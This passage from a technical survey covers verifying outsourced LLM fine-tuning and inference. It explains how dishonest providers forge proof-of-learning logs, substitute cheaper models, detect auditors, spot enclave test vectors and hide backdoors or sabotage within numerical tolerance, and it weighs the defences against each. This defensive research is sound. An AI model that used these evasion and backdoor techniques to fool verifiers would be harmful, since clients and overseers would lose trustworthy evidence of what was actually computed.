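Only one sequence of training steps is then correct, apart from rounding differences. If the provider reorders the examples or changes the starting values, its commitments no longer match the hashes in the contract. If it keeps the right commitments but does something else, it has corrupted a block, and the usual checks apply. If an outsider also needs to be convinced, the seed can come from a public source of random numbers.

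### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

An earlier scheme shows what can happen when the party under audit controls more of these choices. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted a model's owner to be able to prove that it had done the training, either to settle a dispute over a stolen model or to show that outsourced work was correct. The owner keeps a log of the weights at regular intervals, the examples used at each step, signatures of those examples and the settings. A verifier checks that the starting weights look properly random. It then picks the largest updates in each epoch, repeats those stretches of training and accepts the log if

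*d*(*W*′, *W*) ≤ *δ*

where *W* is the recorded set of weights, *W*′ is the recomputed one, *d* is the distance between them and *δ* is the tolerance.

The forger in this scheme has the finished weights and wants to fabricate a log of how they were trained. The forger also has the dataset and may modify it, but does not know the random choices used in the real training. Jia and colleagues argued that working backward from the finished weights takes at least as much computing as training does, and their experiments supported this. They concluded that producing a false log would take at least as much work as producing an honest one.

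Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented false logs that took less computation to produce and still passed verification. The forger draws random starting weights instead of working backward, and arranges them so that the largest values are in the same positions as in the finished model. It then fills the log with evenly spaced points between the two sets of weights, each within *δ* of the next. Finally, it makes tiny changes to the training images until they produce almost no gradient. When the verifier trains on these images, the model barely changes, so it ends up within the tolerance of the next recorded point.

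Ten rounds of adjustment reduced the squared length of the gradient from about 61 to 0.12, and the changes to the images were invisible. A genuine log for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, took 78,000 gradient computations. Zhang and colleagues count about 31,000 for a false log of 1,000 steps. They concede that the attack fails if the verifier already knows the dataset and can check it for alterations. AFTUNE's client can do this because it supplied the data.

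Fang and colleagues agreed that the scheme was insecure but found this forgery less general than it looked. It depended on long intervals between checkpoints and a loose tolerance, both of which the verifier should set. They then devised two attacks that are simpler and need less computation.

The first forgery again fills the log with evenly spaced points, but states a learning rate close to zero. At that rate any data barely moves the weights, so the examples can be random, and the log passes even if the verifier checks every step. The second exploits the verifier's rule of checking the largest updates. In each epoch the forger includes five genuine training updates with a very high learning rate and invents the rest. A verifier that checks the five largest sees only the genuine ones.

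Neither attack would work in this form against AFTUNE. The contract sets the learning rate, so the enclave can use the agreed value. The client randomly picks blocks to check after the provider submits its commitments, so the provider cannot steer the checks toward blocks it computed honestly. AFTUNE also compares activations and gradients, whereas Proof-of-Learning compares only weights. A provider can easily make up evenly spaced weights, but to get the matching activations it has to run the client's data through the model, which is most of the work it would want to avoid.

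Fang and colleagues also proposed making the tolerance proportional to the size of the update. This stopped every attack known at the time, though they could not prove that it would stop others. They concluded that Proof-of-Learning could not yet be proved secure because a proof would require solving open problems in the theory of training. One of these is whether someone who knows the finished weights can find a valid path to them with less computation than training takes. The problem is easier for AFTUNE because the client fixes the starting point and the data, and can also fix the order. The provider must therefore reproduce one particular path instead of choosing a convenient one, though this does not prove that no shortcut exists.

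Fang and colleagues note that a forger that must commit to its data has to create false data for the entire log before submitting it, not just for the steps the verifier selects. Timestamps prevent the forger from copying someone else's log later. AFTUNE's provider sends hashes during training, so it cannot revise early records after seeing how the model turned out. It could still train briefly in secret beforehand and then send invented hashes at a believable pace, which only recomputation would catch.

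### Forging the data afterwards

A related attack, data forging, tries to falsify the record of which data produced a model. The forger keeps the recorded weights but replaces a batch in the log with a different batch that gives nearly the same update. In the basic method, the forger assembles many candidate batches from other examples and keeps the one whose update is closest to the original. A company could use this to deny that it had trained on private or copyrighted material.

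Earlier papers on data forging claimed that the errors it leaves look like ordinary rounding noise. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) compared forging errors with rounding noise on several types of network, including transformers, and found that the errors were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier that measures the noise first and sets its tolerance accordingly can therefore detect the existing attacks.

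Researchers disagree about how strict that tolerance should be. Suliman and colleagues report that Baluta and colleagues would accept no difference, since the same operations in the same order always give the same result. Baluta and colleagues also proved that existing forging methods cannot achieve a perfect match. Suliman and colleagues reply that exact repetition requires the original hardware and software, which a verifier often doesn't have. In AFTUNE, for example, the enclave and the GPUs round differently.

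Better forgeries may be possible. Suliman and colleagues show that infinitely many batches may give exactly the same gradient if the examples can contain any numbers. It is hard to find one made up of valid examples, such as images with whole-number pixel values between 0 and 255. The researchers suspect that this is computationally infeasible even for simple models, but have not proved it.

Forging is a limited threat to a client that supplies its own data. If the provider trains on a poisoned batch and records the client's batch in its place, the check succeeds only if both batches give nearly the same update, so the poisoned batch has changed the model at that step hardly more than the genuine one would have. The threat is greater when the provider may choose the batches, because it can look for genuine examples that imitate a poisoned update, as Shumailov and colleagues did, and then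 train on them openly. A tighter tolerance would not reveal this, because the recorded and recomputed values agree, but fixing the batches in the contract would prevent it.

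## Cheating during inference

A completed training audit gives the client the hash of its fine-tuned model and evidence that the model was trained honestly, but the provider could still run the base model or a distilled copy when a request arrives. Jin and colleagues therefore argue that both training and inference need protection. Training is a single job, whereas a deployed model may answer millions of requests, and the provider can decide how to treat each one after seeing it. Cheating on even a small share of them saves the provider money for as long as the service runs.

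### What an answer must be bound to

A provider answers honestly if it runs the agreed model on the agreed input with the agreed settings. To check an answer, the client needs a record that links the model, the full prompt, the rule and random numbers used to select each token, and the text the client received. If the record omits any of these, the provider could cheat.

If a record doesn't identify the model, the provider can serve a smaller one, or a quantized copy that needs less memory and often gives the same answers. The provider can also mix models, which no single response would reveal. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes "partial substitution", in which a cheaper model answers some requests while the provider bills for the advertised model on all of them.

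If the record omits the full prompt, the provider can add instructions that the client never sees, as someone at xAI did with Grok, or truncate a long document to save computation. The model then runs correctly, but on a prompt that the client did not send. A client can hash its own message but not instructions that the provider keeps secret. The provider could commit to a hash of those instructions at the start of the contract, and an enclave could then confirm that the same instructions preceded each request it checks.

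The settings matter because a language model does not produce text directly. For each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token it knows, and a sampling rule picks one. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the rule that most modern inference software uses:

chosen token = the *i* with the largest ℓᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice, and *g*ᵢ is a random number that the program derives from a seed. Suppose "yes" has a logit of 2.0 and "no" has 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the model outputs "no". Anyone with the same logits and seed gets the same answer. At temperature zero the random numbers have no effect, and the model always picks the token with the highest logit.

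If nobody fixes the seed, the provider can choose among likely answers. Suppose a client asks which of two suppliers to hire, and the model would name each of them half the time. The provider could always deliver the answer that favors the supplier who pays it. Running the model again would not expose that answer as false, because the model could have given it. Letting the provider choose the seed is hardly better, because it can try different seeds until it gets the answer it wants. An answer with a one in five chance takes five tries on average. The seed should therefore come from the client.

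Finally, the provider might run the model faithfully, record everything and then send the client something else, such as an edited answer, a template or a cached reply to a similar question. The record would pass every check, but it would belong to a different answer. The client can prevent this by comparing the text it received with the tokens in the record. A new seed for each request also exposes many cached replies, since a fresh run would usually choose different words. (At temperature zero, a cached reply to an identical prompt has the same words as a fresh one, so the client loses only the computation it paid for.)

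AFTUNE's inference protocol covers the model, the input and the output, but Jin and colleagues do not mention the temperature or the seed. A client that samples at a temperature above zero would have to add both to the record.

### Testing from outside

Most clients have no such record. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and have no control over sampling or internal logs. They can still send questions and study the answers. In fingerprinting, they ask questions that different models tend to answer differently and compare the replies with those of known models. They can also collect many answers from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then test whether both sets could have come from the same source. *AgentProv* (2026) recounts that one such test, Gao, Liang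 and Guestrin's Model Equality Testing, flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models.

Honest providers also use different temperatures, default instructions and limits on which tokens the model may choose, so a test has to allow for some variation. According to *API-TAIL*, other tests that accept the same range of honest settings have no power to detect a provider that substitutes 10 percent of responses, given 200 requests. Its own method scores each response separately, by how improbable the text is under the claimed model. If typical responses at a given temperature average 100 on this measure with a standard deviation of 10, a response at 140 is four standard deviations above the average and scores 4. Different settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model writes individual responses that look unusual at any temperature.

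A provider can defeat any of these tests if it recognizes the auditor. Testers like temperature zero because the answers are easy to compare. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a malicious provider could run the right model at temperature zero and a degraded one at every other setting. It could also watch for known benchmark questions, repeated prompts or an auditor's account. Serving a few hundred requests honestly costs the provider very little, and the test then passes because those requests were handled correctly.

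A provider may be able to pass an audit without recognizing the auditor. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites GhostPrint, a technique that fine-tunes a weaker model to pass fingerprinting tests. *AgentProv* examines which software tools a model chooses to call, partly because text-based tests can wrongly flag honest providers. It told the models apart in all 630 pairs tested, but a provider that recognized the test could still answer it with the right model.

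A client can make its test questions harder for the provider to recognize by sending them from ordinary accounts, with ordinary settings, among its real requests. As with training, the client can more dependably avoid this problem by choosing which requests to check only after the provider has answered them and committed to its records.

### An audit of API resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including to customers in countries that the official vendors do not serve. It found 17 of these services, which 187 research papers had used. Between September and December 2025, it compared eight models at each of three popular services with the official APIs.

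The fingerprints of 11 endpoints, or 45.83 percent, matched the wrong model. Three others matched the right model but were unusually far from the official fingerprint. One service charged 1.09 times the official price for GPT-4o-mini, but its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two services seemed to send requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model to a version that does not reason at length before answering.

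To measure the error rates of their methods, Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints and made three of them secretly serve another model. Fingerprinting missed 5 percent of the substitutions and wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest cases. At that 3 percent rate, we would expect fewer than one false alarm among 24 honest endpoints, so false alarms cannot explain 11 failures. Model Equality Testing missed 18.67 percent of the substitutions.

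The fingerprints are less convincing as evidence of which models the services actually ran. Four of the 11 failures pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which makes little sense for a service trying to cut costs. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a model with only 9 billion parameters. Yet they scored only 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official API on AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test. Such a weak model should have scored much lower. Zhang and colleagues accept that a match supports but does not prove a model's identity.

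The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why checking a model's identity is not enough. All three services passed the fingerprint test, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82 percent at the official API to about 37 percent at each service. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced.

A benchmark can also miss a substitution. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves, it scored 42.93 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 44.61 percent for GPT-4o-mini. A client that tested only with GPQA would probably not have noticed the substitution, though the gap on AIME was much wider, at 3.33 percent against 14.44 percent. A service's price did not predict how much accuracy it lost.

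These findings apply to resellers, most of them run by anonymous individuals. They do not show that official vendors cheat, since the study used the vendors' answers as its standard. Poor service can also be accidental. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its software from choosing the most likely tokens and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. They also cite tests of companies hosting the open model Kimi K2, in which some companies' tool calls were only 61 to 72 percent similar to those of a reference version.

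### Evidence from the computation

With AFTUNE, an enclave can later recompute part of any request from the provider's records. A provider that used a smaller model has no genuine records from the agreed one. If it invents them, every block of that request is corrupt, so checking any one block is enough to expose it. The number of requests checked matters more than the number of blocks checked per request. As in training, 29 random checks have a 95 percent chance of exposing a provider that cheats on a tenth of the work. For Llama-3.1-8B, these checks take about six minutes of enclave time if the provider computes in at least 32-bit precision, which Jin and colleagues consider the minimum for checking inference. Random checks are again likely to miss rare tampering, so a client should also check the answers it relies on most.

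A provider can produce genuine records for an answer that the agreed model did not write. It generates the text with a cheap model, then runs the agreed model over the finished text in a single pass and records the activations. These activations match when a verifier recomputes them. Karvonen and colleagues identify this weakness in methods that compare a model's internal states, because such methods show only that the model could have processed the text.

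They add that such a provider saves nothing on computation, because it still has to run the right model. That seems too strong, since they also report that a model often reads finished text three to five times as fast as it writes. The extra pass might therefore take only 20 to 33 percent of the computing time of honest generation. If the cheap model needs a tenth of the agreed model's computing time, the provider still saves more than half. To prevent this, the client has to check how the provider chose the tokens. In AFTUNE, an enclave that recomputes the top block could apply the agreed sampling rule and seed to the block's output and compare the result with the delivered text.

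### Fingerprints of tokens and hidden states

Token-DiFR, one of two methods that Karvonen and colleagues propose, checks the choice of tokens directly. The checker runs the agreed model over the finished answer with the same seed and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. The score for a position is

*δ* = (ℓ*ᵥ* + *T* × *g*ᵥ) − (ℓ*ₚ* + *T* × *g*ₚ)

where *v* is the checker's token and *p* is the provider's. If they agree, the score is zero. In the earlier example, a provider that delivered "yes" instead of "no" would score 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3. Honest providers sometimes get a positive score too, because rounding can tip the balance when two totals are almost equal. The checker therefore averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

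The researchers tested three open models with about a million tokens for each configuration. Over 98 percent of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. After 300 tokens, Token-DiFR identified a model with weights quantized to 4 bits almost perfectly. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory of the earlier text in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the basic score missed a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 because differences between GPU types hid it. Using the same GPU type on both sides, or giving more weight to rare large differences, solved this.

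A simpler test ignores the seed and measures only the probability the agreed model assigns to the provider's tokens. It also detected quantization, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by adjusting the quantized model's temperature until the average looked right. This adjustment did not work against Token-DiFR, because the seed leaves the provider very little freedom over which tokens to deliver.

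Hidden states, the activations inside the model, give stronger evidence per token because they differ even when the chosen words are the same. TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the final hidden layer. Activation-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, multiplies the activations by a random matrix to reduce thousands of numbers to a short list. The checker does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two lists. Activation-DiFR could detect 4-bit quantization from two tokens. It needed 0.31 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit working memory in Llama-3.1-8B, while TOPLOC needed 0.63 for the same accuracy.

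Karvonen and colleagues report that TOPLOC fails to detect quantization with its standard threshold, which is the same for every model. When they fitted a threshold to each model, it detected quantization after a few tokens. The weakness therefore seems to lie in the threshold rather than in the recorded activations.

SVIP, by Sun and colleagues, also requires the provider to return hidden states, which the client checks with specially designed tasks. Jin and colleagues note that SVIP addresses only the use of cheaper models during inference.

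TOPLOC and both DiFR methods require the checker to have the model's weights, so they suit open models or vendors that want to test their own systems. A client of a proprietary model would need someone else to run the comparison, perhaps in an enclave on the provider's machines.

### Commitments across layers

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, try to spare the client from running the model at all. Their method treats the recorded activations as values of a polynomial *f*. The provider commits to *f* by evaluating it, in encoded form, at a secret point. When the client asks for the value at a point *ω*, the provider answers *y* and proves it with the quotient

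*q*(*X*) = (*f*(*X*) − *y*) / (*X* − *ω*)

The division leaves no remainder only if *f*(*ω*) equals *y*. For example, if *f*(*X*) = 2*X* + 3, the value at 1 is 5, and (2*X* + 3 − 5) / (*X* − 1) is 2. A false claim of 6 leaves a remainder, so the provider has no valid quotient to submit.

The version described above uses polynomials with one variable. Baser and colleagues use polynomials with several, which match how a model's activations are arranged by layer and position. Fitting a polynomial to 4,096 values took 4.1 seconds with one variable and 0.125 seconds with two. For LLaMA2, the whole scheme added 0.97 percent to inference time for the provider and 0.12 percent for the client, which needs no GPU.

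Baser and colleagues acknowledge that a valid proof, like a matching hash, does not show that the value came from running the model. The chance of accepting a wrong answer depends on which parts of the computation the client challenges. The client ranks the model's layers and concentrates its challenges on those that matter most to the output. Because the model is public, a provider could compute the same ranking, so the client should choose some challenges at random. The scheme also relies on a trusted party to create the secret point and keep it hidden.

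The table compares the methods.

| Method | Assumed adversary | What the checker needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFTUNE | Provider that controls everything outside the enclave | An enclave, and hashes for each request | Unchecked requests; biased token choices, unless the client adds a check |
| SVIP | Provider that runs a cheaper model | Hidden states from the provider | Other forms of tampering |
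| TOPLOC | Provider that changes the model, prompt or precision | Weights, a GPU and the provider's fingerprints | Who or what chose the tokens; quantization, at the standard threshold |
| Token-DiFR | Provider that departs from the agreed model, precision, settings or seed | Weights, a GPU and a shared seed | Subtle changes to a single short answer |
| Activation-DiFR | Provider that degrades the model's computation | Weights, a GPU and the provider's fingerprints | Who or what chose the tokens |
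| TensorCommitments | Provider that may run an altered model | A published model and a trusted setup | Errors in parts that the client does not challenge |

For an open model, Token-DiFR with a seed from the client seems the best choice, because it covers the sampling settings and the provider's only extra work is accepting the seed. It has not been tested with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up inference by having a small model draft tokens for a larger one to check. For a proprietary model, AFTUNE is the only one of these methods that keeps the weights secret without requiring the client to trust the provider's own comparison.

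### Sharing the work with an untrusted GPU

All of these methods detect a false answer only after the client has received it. An enclave that took part in every request could block a false answer before it reaches the client, but running a large model entirely inside a processor enclave is slow. Some designs therefore let the enclave direct the work and send the heavy arithmetic to an ordinary GPU. *Slalom*, an early example from 2019, did this for image-recognition networks. Its Intel SGX enclave sent the linear layers, which are mostly matrix multiplications, to an untrusted GPU and checked the results. This raised throughput by a factor of 6 to 20, or 4 to 11 if the enclave also hid the data from the GPU.

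An enclave can hide an input *X* by adding random noise *M* before sending it to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the sum by the weights *W* and returns *WX* + *WM*, and the enclave subtracts *WM*. But computing *WM* for new noise takes the same kind of multiplication that the enclave is offloading to the GPU. Several later systems save time by computing *WM* in advance for a few noise vectors, then mixing the vectors and their results in new proportions for each request.

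Two systems named Soter and TSQP use the same shortcut to check integrity. They slip test vectors with known results in among the real data. Soter's enclave stores ten vectors, *m*₁ to *m*₁₀, together with the correct result *F*(*m*ᵢ) for each, and builds every new test from them:

*m*′ = *α*₁*m*₁ + … + *α*₁₀*m*₁₀

The weights *α* are random. Because the operation *F* is linear, the enclave can compute the expected result by adding up the stored results with the same weights. If the GPU returns anything else, the enclave stops the session.

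In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed that these tests can be recognized. If the enclave stored only one vector, say (1, 2, 3), every test would be a multiple of it, such as (2, 4, 6) or (5, 10, 15), and anyone watching the traffic would soon notice the repeated direction. Combinations of ten vectors vary more but still span only ten dimensions, while the real data in a large language model has thousands. By comparing batches, an attacker can find the ten-dimensional space that all the batches share, then answer the tests correctly and alter everything else.

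Reused noise also broke the secrecy of TransLinkGuard, which hides a model's weights by shuffling them. Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model in about six minutes, and their method scaled to models with 405 billion parameters. Slalom is a different protocol, so these results do not by themselves show that it is insecure.

The attacks worked even though the researchers assumed a perfect enclave. So even if an enclave is secure, its messages to the GPU may reveal its secrets. For a design that splits the work between the enclave and the GPU, the threat model should let the adversary record those messages over many requests and should state how often the enclave may reuse each secret. Generating new random vectors for each test would remove this weakness but require more computation in the enclave. If the cloud provider owns the model, the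 integrity attack is the client's main concern.

### Whether vendors offer attested inference

GPU enclaves run the whole model in protected hardware, so the work doesn't need to be split. Large cloud companies rent out machines for confidential computing, and smaller hosts such as Tinfoil serve models on them.

It is harder to establish how many of the largest API vendors let ordinary clients verify the server that answers them. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the inference stage, using evidence from four vendors, and found that 15 had a commercial technical basis in production. That rating requires only that a major provider use the underlying technology, not that it offer clients a complete check. The survey also covers monitoring and enforcement, so the 15 are not all ways to verify a computation.

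Ansari adds that this readiness holds only if the company deploying the model cooperates. A hostile company might subvert the attestation or lie about which model it runs. None of the 20 mechanisms was adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer. The count of 15 is therefore weak evidence of how well a client could protect itself from a dishonest provider.

An attestation report cannot show that the enclave loaded the advertised model unless the vendor has published a hash of the weights, which proprietary vendors do not appear to do. A client considering a proprietary service should ask for the weight hash, the server's source code and proof that the encrypted connection ends inside the attested enclave. If the vendor cannot supply them, the client can only test the service from outside.

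## Changes hidden within numerical tolerance

Checks that recompute a provider's work have to accept small differences, because two machines rarely get exactly the same numbers even when both do the work correctly. A provider can try to hide a deliberate change by keeping it small enough to be accepted.

### Why honest machines disagree

A computer stores each number with a fixed count of digits and rounds off the rest. Language models commonly use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only the even ones from there to 512. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on the order of addition:

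- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256 both times
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

Each number produced by a matrix multiplication in a large model is the sum of thousands of products. Different GPUs and their software add these products in different orders (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *The Blind Spots of Detection*), and even two runs on the same GPU can differ (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025, *TAO*). The order can change the result because of rounding. In bfloat16, which has 8 significant binary digits, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Chips usually keep the running total at higher precision and round only the stored result, so typical errors are smaller than in this example, but they do not disappear. In float32, which has 24 significant binary digits, the same problem starts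 at 16,777,216.

AFTUNE's enclave therefore accepts a block if the relative L2 error between the recorded and recomputed values is at most the tolerance *τ*. Jin and colleagues write that *τ* depends on the number format and on how much error is acceptable, but they do not give a value.

Measurements by Shi and colleagues suggest how much honest runs differ in bfloat16. They ran three language models with 27 to 31 billion parameters on two types of GPU and compared the activations after the first fifth of the layers. The 90th percentile of the relative difference across inputs was between 0.38 and 0.88 percent, depending on the model. A tolerance set at that level would reject about one honest run in ten, so a usable tolerance would have to be wider.

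Relative L2 error can also be small when an individual number changes a lot. An array of a million ones has an L2 norm of 1,000, so doubling one entry gives a relative error of 0.1 percent.

### AFTUNE's two experiments

Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit the numerical tolerance in two language models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B) and two image models (DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large).

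In the first experiment, on inference, the researchers looked for the smallest changes to the recorded activations that would alter the model's prediction, either to any other answer or to one the attacker had chosen. The attacker could change the activations at every block boundary at once. Boundaries near the output needed the smallest changes because fewer layers separate them from the answer.

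With bfloat16, many successful changes were about as small as the rounding error in honest runs, or smaller, so any *τ* loose enough to accept honest work would also accept those changes. With float32, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and far below even the smallest successful change. Jin and colleagues therefore treat float32 as the minimum precision for checking inference.

They add that the bfloat16 attack would be hard to carry out on live requests, because the provider would have to solve an optimization problem for each prompt and clients expect an answer almost immediately. But they call this a practical mitigation, not a security guarantee. A provider has plenty of time if the client submits an overnight batch, or if the provider can predict the prompt. It also has time if the client accepts the hashes late, because it can send a false answer at once and work out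 suitable records afterwards. A client should therefore require the hashes together with the answer.

In the second experiment, which concerned training, the attacker changed the model's parameters either to plant a backdoor or to make the model give a wrong output for a particular input. Successful changes were orders of magnitude larger than the numerical error from honest recomputation of the parameters, even with bfloat16.

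To estimate the smallest change an attacker would need, the researchers optimized each attack for a single sample and let it change all the parameters at once. A practical attack would usually have to work on many inputs and would need larger changes. The result is a useful estimate but not a proven lower bound, since a better search might find a smaller change.

The comparison also leaves out the size of an ordinary training update. Suppose a weight is 1 and an honest block of training moves it to 1.001. With a tolerance of 0.2 percent, the provider could leave the weight at 1 and still pass. The tolerance must therefore be small compared with both an honest update and an attack. Fang and colleagues propose making the tolerance in Proof-of-Learning proportional to the update, which would meet this requirement.

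### Whether permitted changes add up

Each AFTUNE check starts from the values the provider recorded at the block's edge. If those values already contain a small permitted change, the enclave still allows another change of the same size on top of it. Every block would pass, so checking all of them would not help.

Within a single run of a model, the changes can grow from layer to layer. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes the worst case with a rule of this form:

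*D*ₗ = *a* × *D*ₗ₋₁ + *b*

Here *D*ₗ is the largest possible deviation after layer *l*, *a* is the largest factor by which a layer can magnify an incoming deviation, and *b* is the layer's own rounding error. If *b* is one unit, the limit after 32 layers is 32 units when *a* is 1 and more than four billion units when *a* is 2. Real deviations are usually far smaller than this limit, but in the paper's tests with float16, another 16-bit format, the limit grew too large to certify anything useful.

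An attacker who designs the model can make the problem worse. *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* (Zamir, 2026) shows that any neural network has an equivalent version in which errors the size of ordinary approximation errors, chosen separately in each layer, can steer the output to any value within a set range. Both versions behave identically when run exactly, so ordinary tests would not distinguish them. The provider of a proprietary model builds the base model before publishing its hash, so the hash could be of such a version. The result is a mathematical construction, and nobody appears to have hidden one in a commercial model.

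Yao and colleagues are more optimistic. Their system, TAO, sets a separate tolerance for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and they report that permitted changes do not naturally compound. None of their attacks succeeded when they used float32 and tolerances measured on real GPUs. With looser limits calculated from the rules of floating-point arithmetic, up to 2.4 percent of attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded.

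These tests, like AFTUNE's activation experiment, cover changes spread across the layers of one run. For fine-tuning, the more serious possibility is that a saboteur spreads small changes within tolerance across many training steps, and none of the experiments described here tests this. A saboteur can make every change in the same direction so that they add up, whereas rounding errors in an honest run often point in different directions and partly cancel.

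For example, the 100,000-example job from earlier sections has 2,344 groups of eight steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the tolerance for parameters is 0.01 percent per group. Random, independent errors would add up to about 0.5 percent, since their total grows with the square root of their number. Changes that all point the same way could add up to about 23 percent.

Longer jobs are therefore more vulnerable. If a backdoor needs a change 100 times as large as the tolerance, the provider could in principle build up that change over 100 blocks. The 2,048-example job in AFTUNE's tests has only 16 groups of steps, which is too few, but the longer job has more than enough.

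Training may undo part of the drift. In the earlier example with a single parameter *w*, each step removes a tenth of the distance to the best value, 3. If the provider adds 0.01 at every step, *w* settles at 3.1, so the total drift is ten times the permitted change. However, training corrects only changes that affect the model's performance on the client's examples. It might do little to remove a backdoor that depends on a phrase absent from those examples.

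AFTUNE's results on parameter changes therefore support its tolerance for a single edit, but not for a long series of edits. Researchers could test a long series by running a full fine-tuning job in which the attacker uses the whole tolerance at every block boundary.

### Faults that appear at another worker

Shi and colleagues showed that permitted changes can be dangerous in distributed inference, where several parties each run part of a model and pass the activations on. They split each of three bfloat16 models among five workers. One dishonest worker tried to make the model stop before giving a useful answer, while keeping the changes to its output within the 90th percentile of the differences seen in honest runs.

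On tests of mathematics, programming and instruction following, the models' success rates fell from 71–98 percent to an average of 3 percent. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. A tolerance that is safe for accidental errors of a given size is therefore unsafe for errors of the same size chosen by an attacker.

The researchers then tried four detection methods on each of the three models. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the method never identified the dishonest worker. It either accepted the altered run or detected a problem only at a later point, after honest workers had processed the altered values and the difference had grown.

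A checker may blame the wrong worker if it compares each worker's output with a separate honest run that starts from the original prompt. The dishonest worker's output differs only slightly from the honest run, so it passes. By the last worker the difference is large, and the checker may blame that worker instead.

Checking each worker on the input it actually received avoids blaming honest workers. Shi and colleagues point out that this still does not expose a dishonest worker whose change is within the tolerance. AFTUNE uses this kind of check. Its enclave could accept an altered block as rounding error, and it would accept the later blocks because they follow correctly from the altered values. A client might then find no fault in a run that gave a useless answer.

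With only one provider, the client has less need to know where the fault began. The client could ask the enclave to start from the client's own input and run every block, feeding each block the enclave's own results instead of the recorded ones. In the experiment, Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed activations, rejected about 99 percent or more of the altered runs when it compared the model's final activations with those of an honest run. TOPLOC was less reliable and accepted all the altered runs of one model.

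A full run of this kind for Llama-3.1-8B would take eight four-layer checks of 12.5 seconds each, or about 100 seconds of enclave time per request. Numerical errors in an honest computation also grow over the longer run, so the client would need a separate tolerance for the final result. For training, the enclave would have to repeat long stretches of the job, which AFTUNE's block structure is meant to avoid.

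TAO's test was the exception, correctly locating every altered run of one model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, when the first worker was dishonest. In that model, honest errors are concentrated, with 1 percent of the activation's dimensions typically accounting for 87 percent of the squared difference. The attack kept the total error small but spread it differently, and TAO checks the distribution of errors as well as their size. AFTUNE could add a similar test, but it would not be enough alone, since TAO's test never located the dishonest worker in the other two models.

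### Tolerance when an enclave checks a GPU

*Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates how numerical tolerance affects the chance of accepting a wrong result. In the paper's system, VeriAttn, an untrusted GPU computes attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. An enclave checks the results before the model uses them.

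For matrix multiplication, the enclave uses a version of GOAT's random-vector test adapted to rounded values, and accepts the result if the two sides differ by no more than a tolerance *ε*. If *σ* is the size of the largest error in any row, the probability of accepting a wrong result is at most

2Φ(*ε*/*σ*) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Repeating the check with new random vectors multiplies these probabilities together.

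| Actual error | Limit for one check | Limit for ten checks |
|---|---|---|
| Half the tolerance | 95% | 63% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 68% | 2% |
| Ten times the tolerance | 8% | About 1 in 100 billion |

Repeating the check is very effective at catching errors well above the tolerance but does little to catch those far below it. An error one hundredth the size of the tolerance would pass practically every time.

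Chen and colleagues set the tolerance at twice the largest error they had seen in honest runs. Their checks caught every fault in 1,000 trials per type of check, raised no false alarms in as many honest runs, and ran 11 to 20 times as fast as recomputing the results. But the faults were random changes of at least 1 percent to individual values, not changes chosen to stay below the tolerance. VeriAttn also selected the same tokens as ordinary inference, but the researchers tested this only on honest runs. Since random changes were almost harmless in Shi and colleagues' experiment, these results do not show that VeriAttn would stop a careful attacker.

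### Higher precision and smaller blocks

Moving from bfloat16 to float32 is the simplest remedy for inference, and AFTUNE's results support it directly. The change doubles the memory for the weights, from about 16 to 32 gigabytes for Llama-3.1-8B, and should also roughly double the size of the activation records. GPUs are also much faster at low precision. Jin and colleagues note that standard GPUs support float32, but they do not report how much it slows the service. TAO's overhead of 0.3 percent does not include this slowdown, because Yao and colleagues measured it against a model already running in float32. Using float32 only in the enclave would not be enough, since the recorded values would still contain the GPU's bfloat16 errors.

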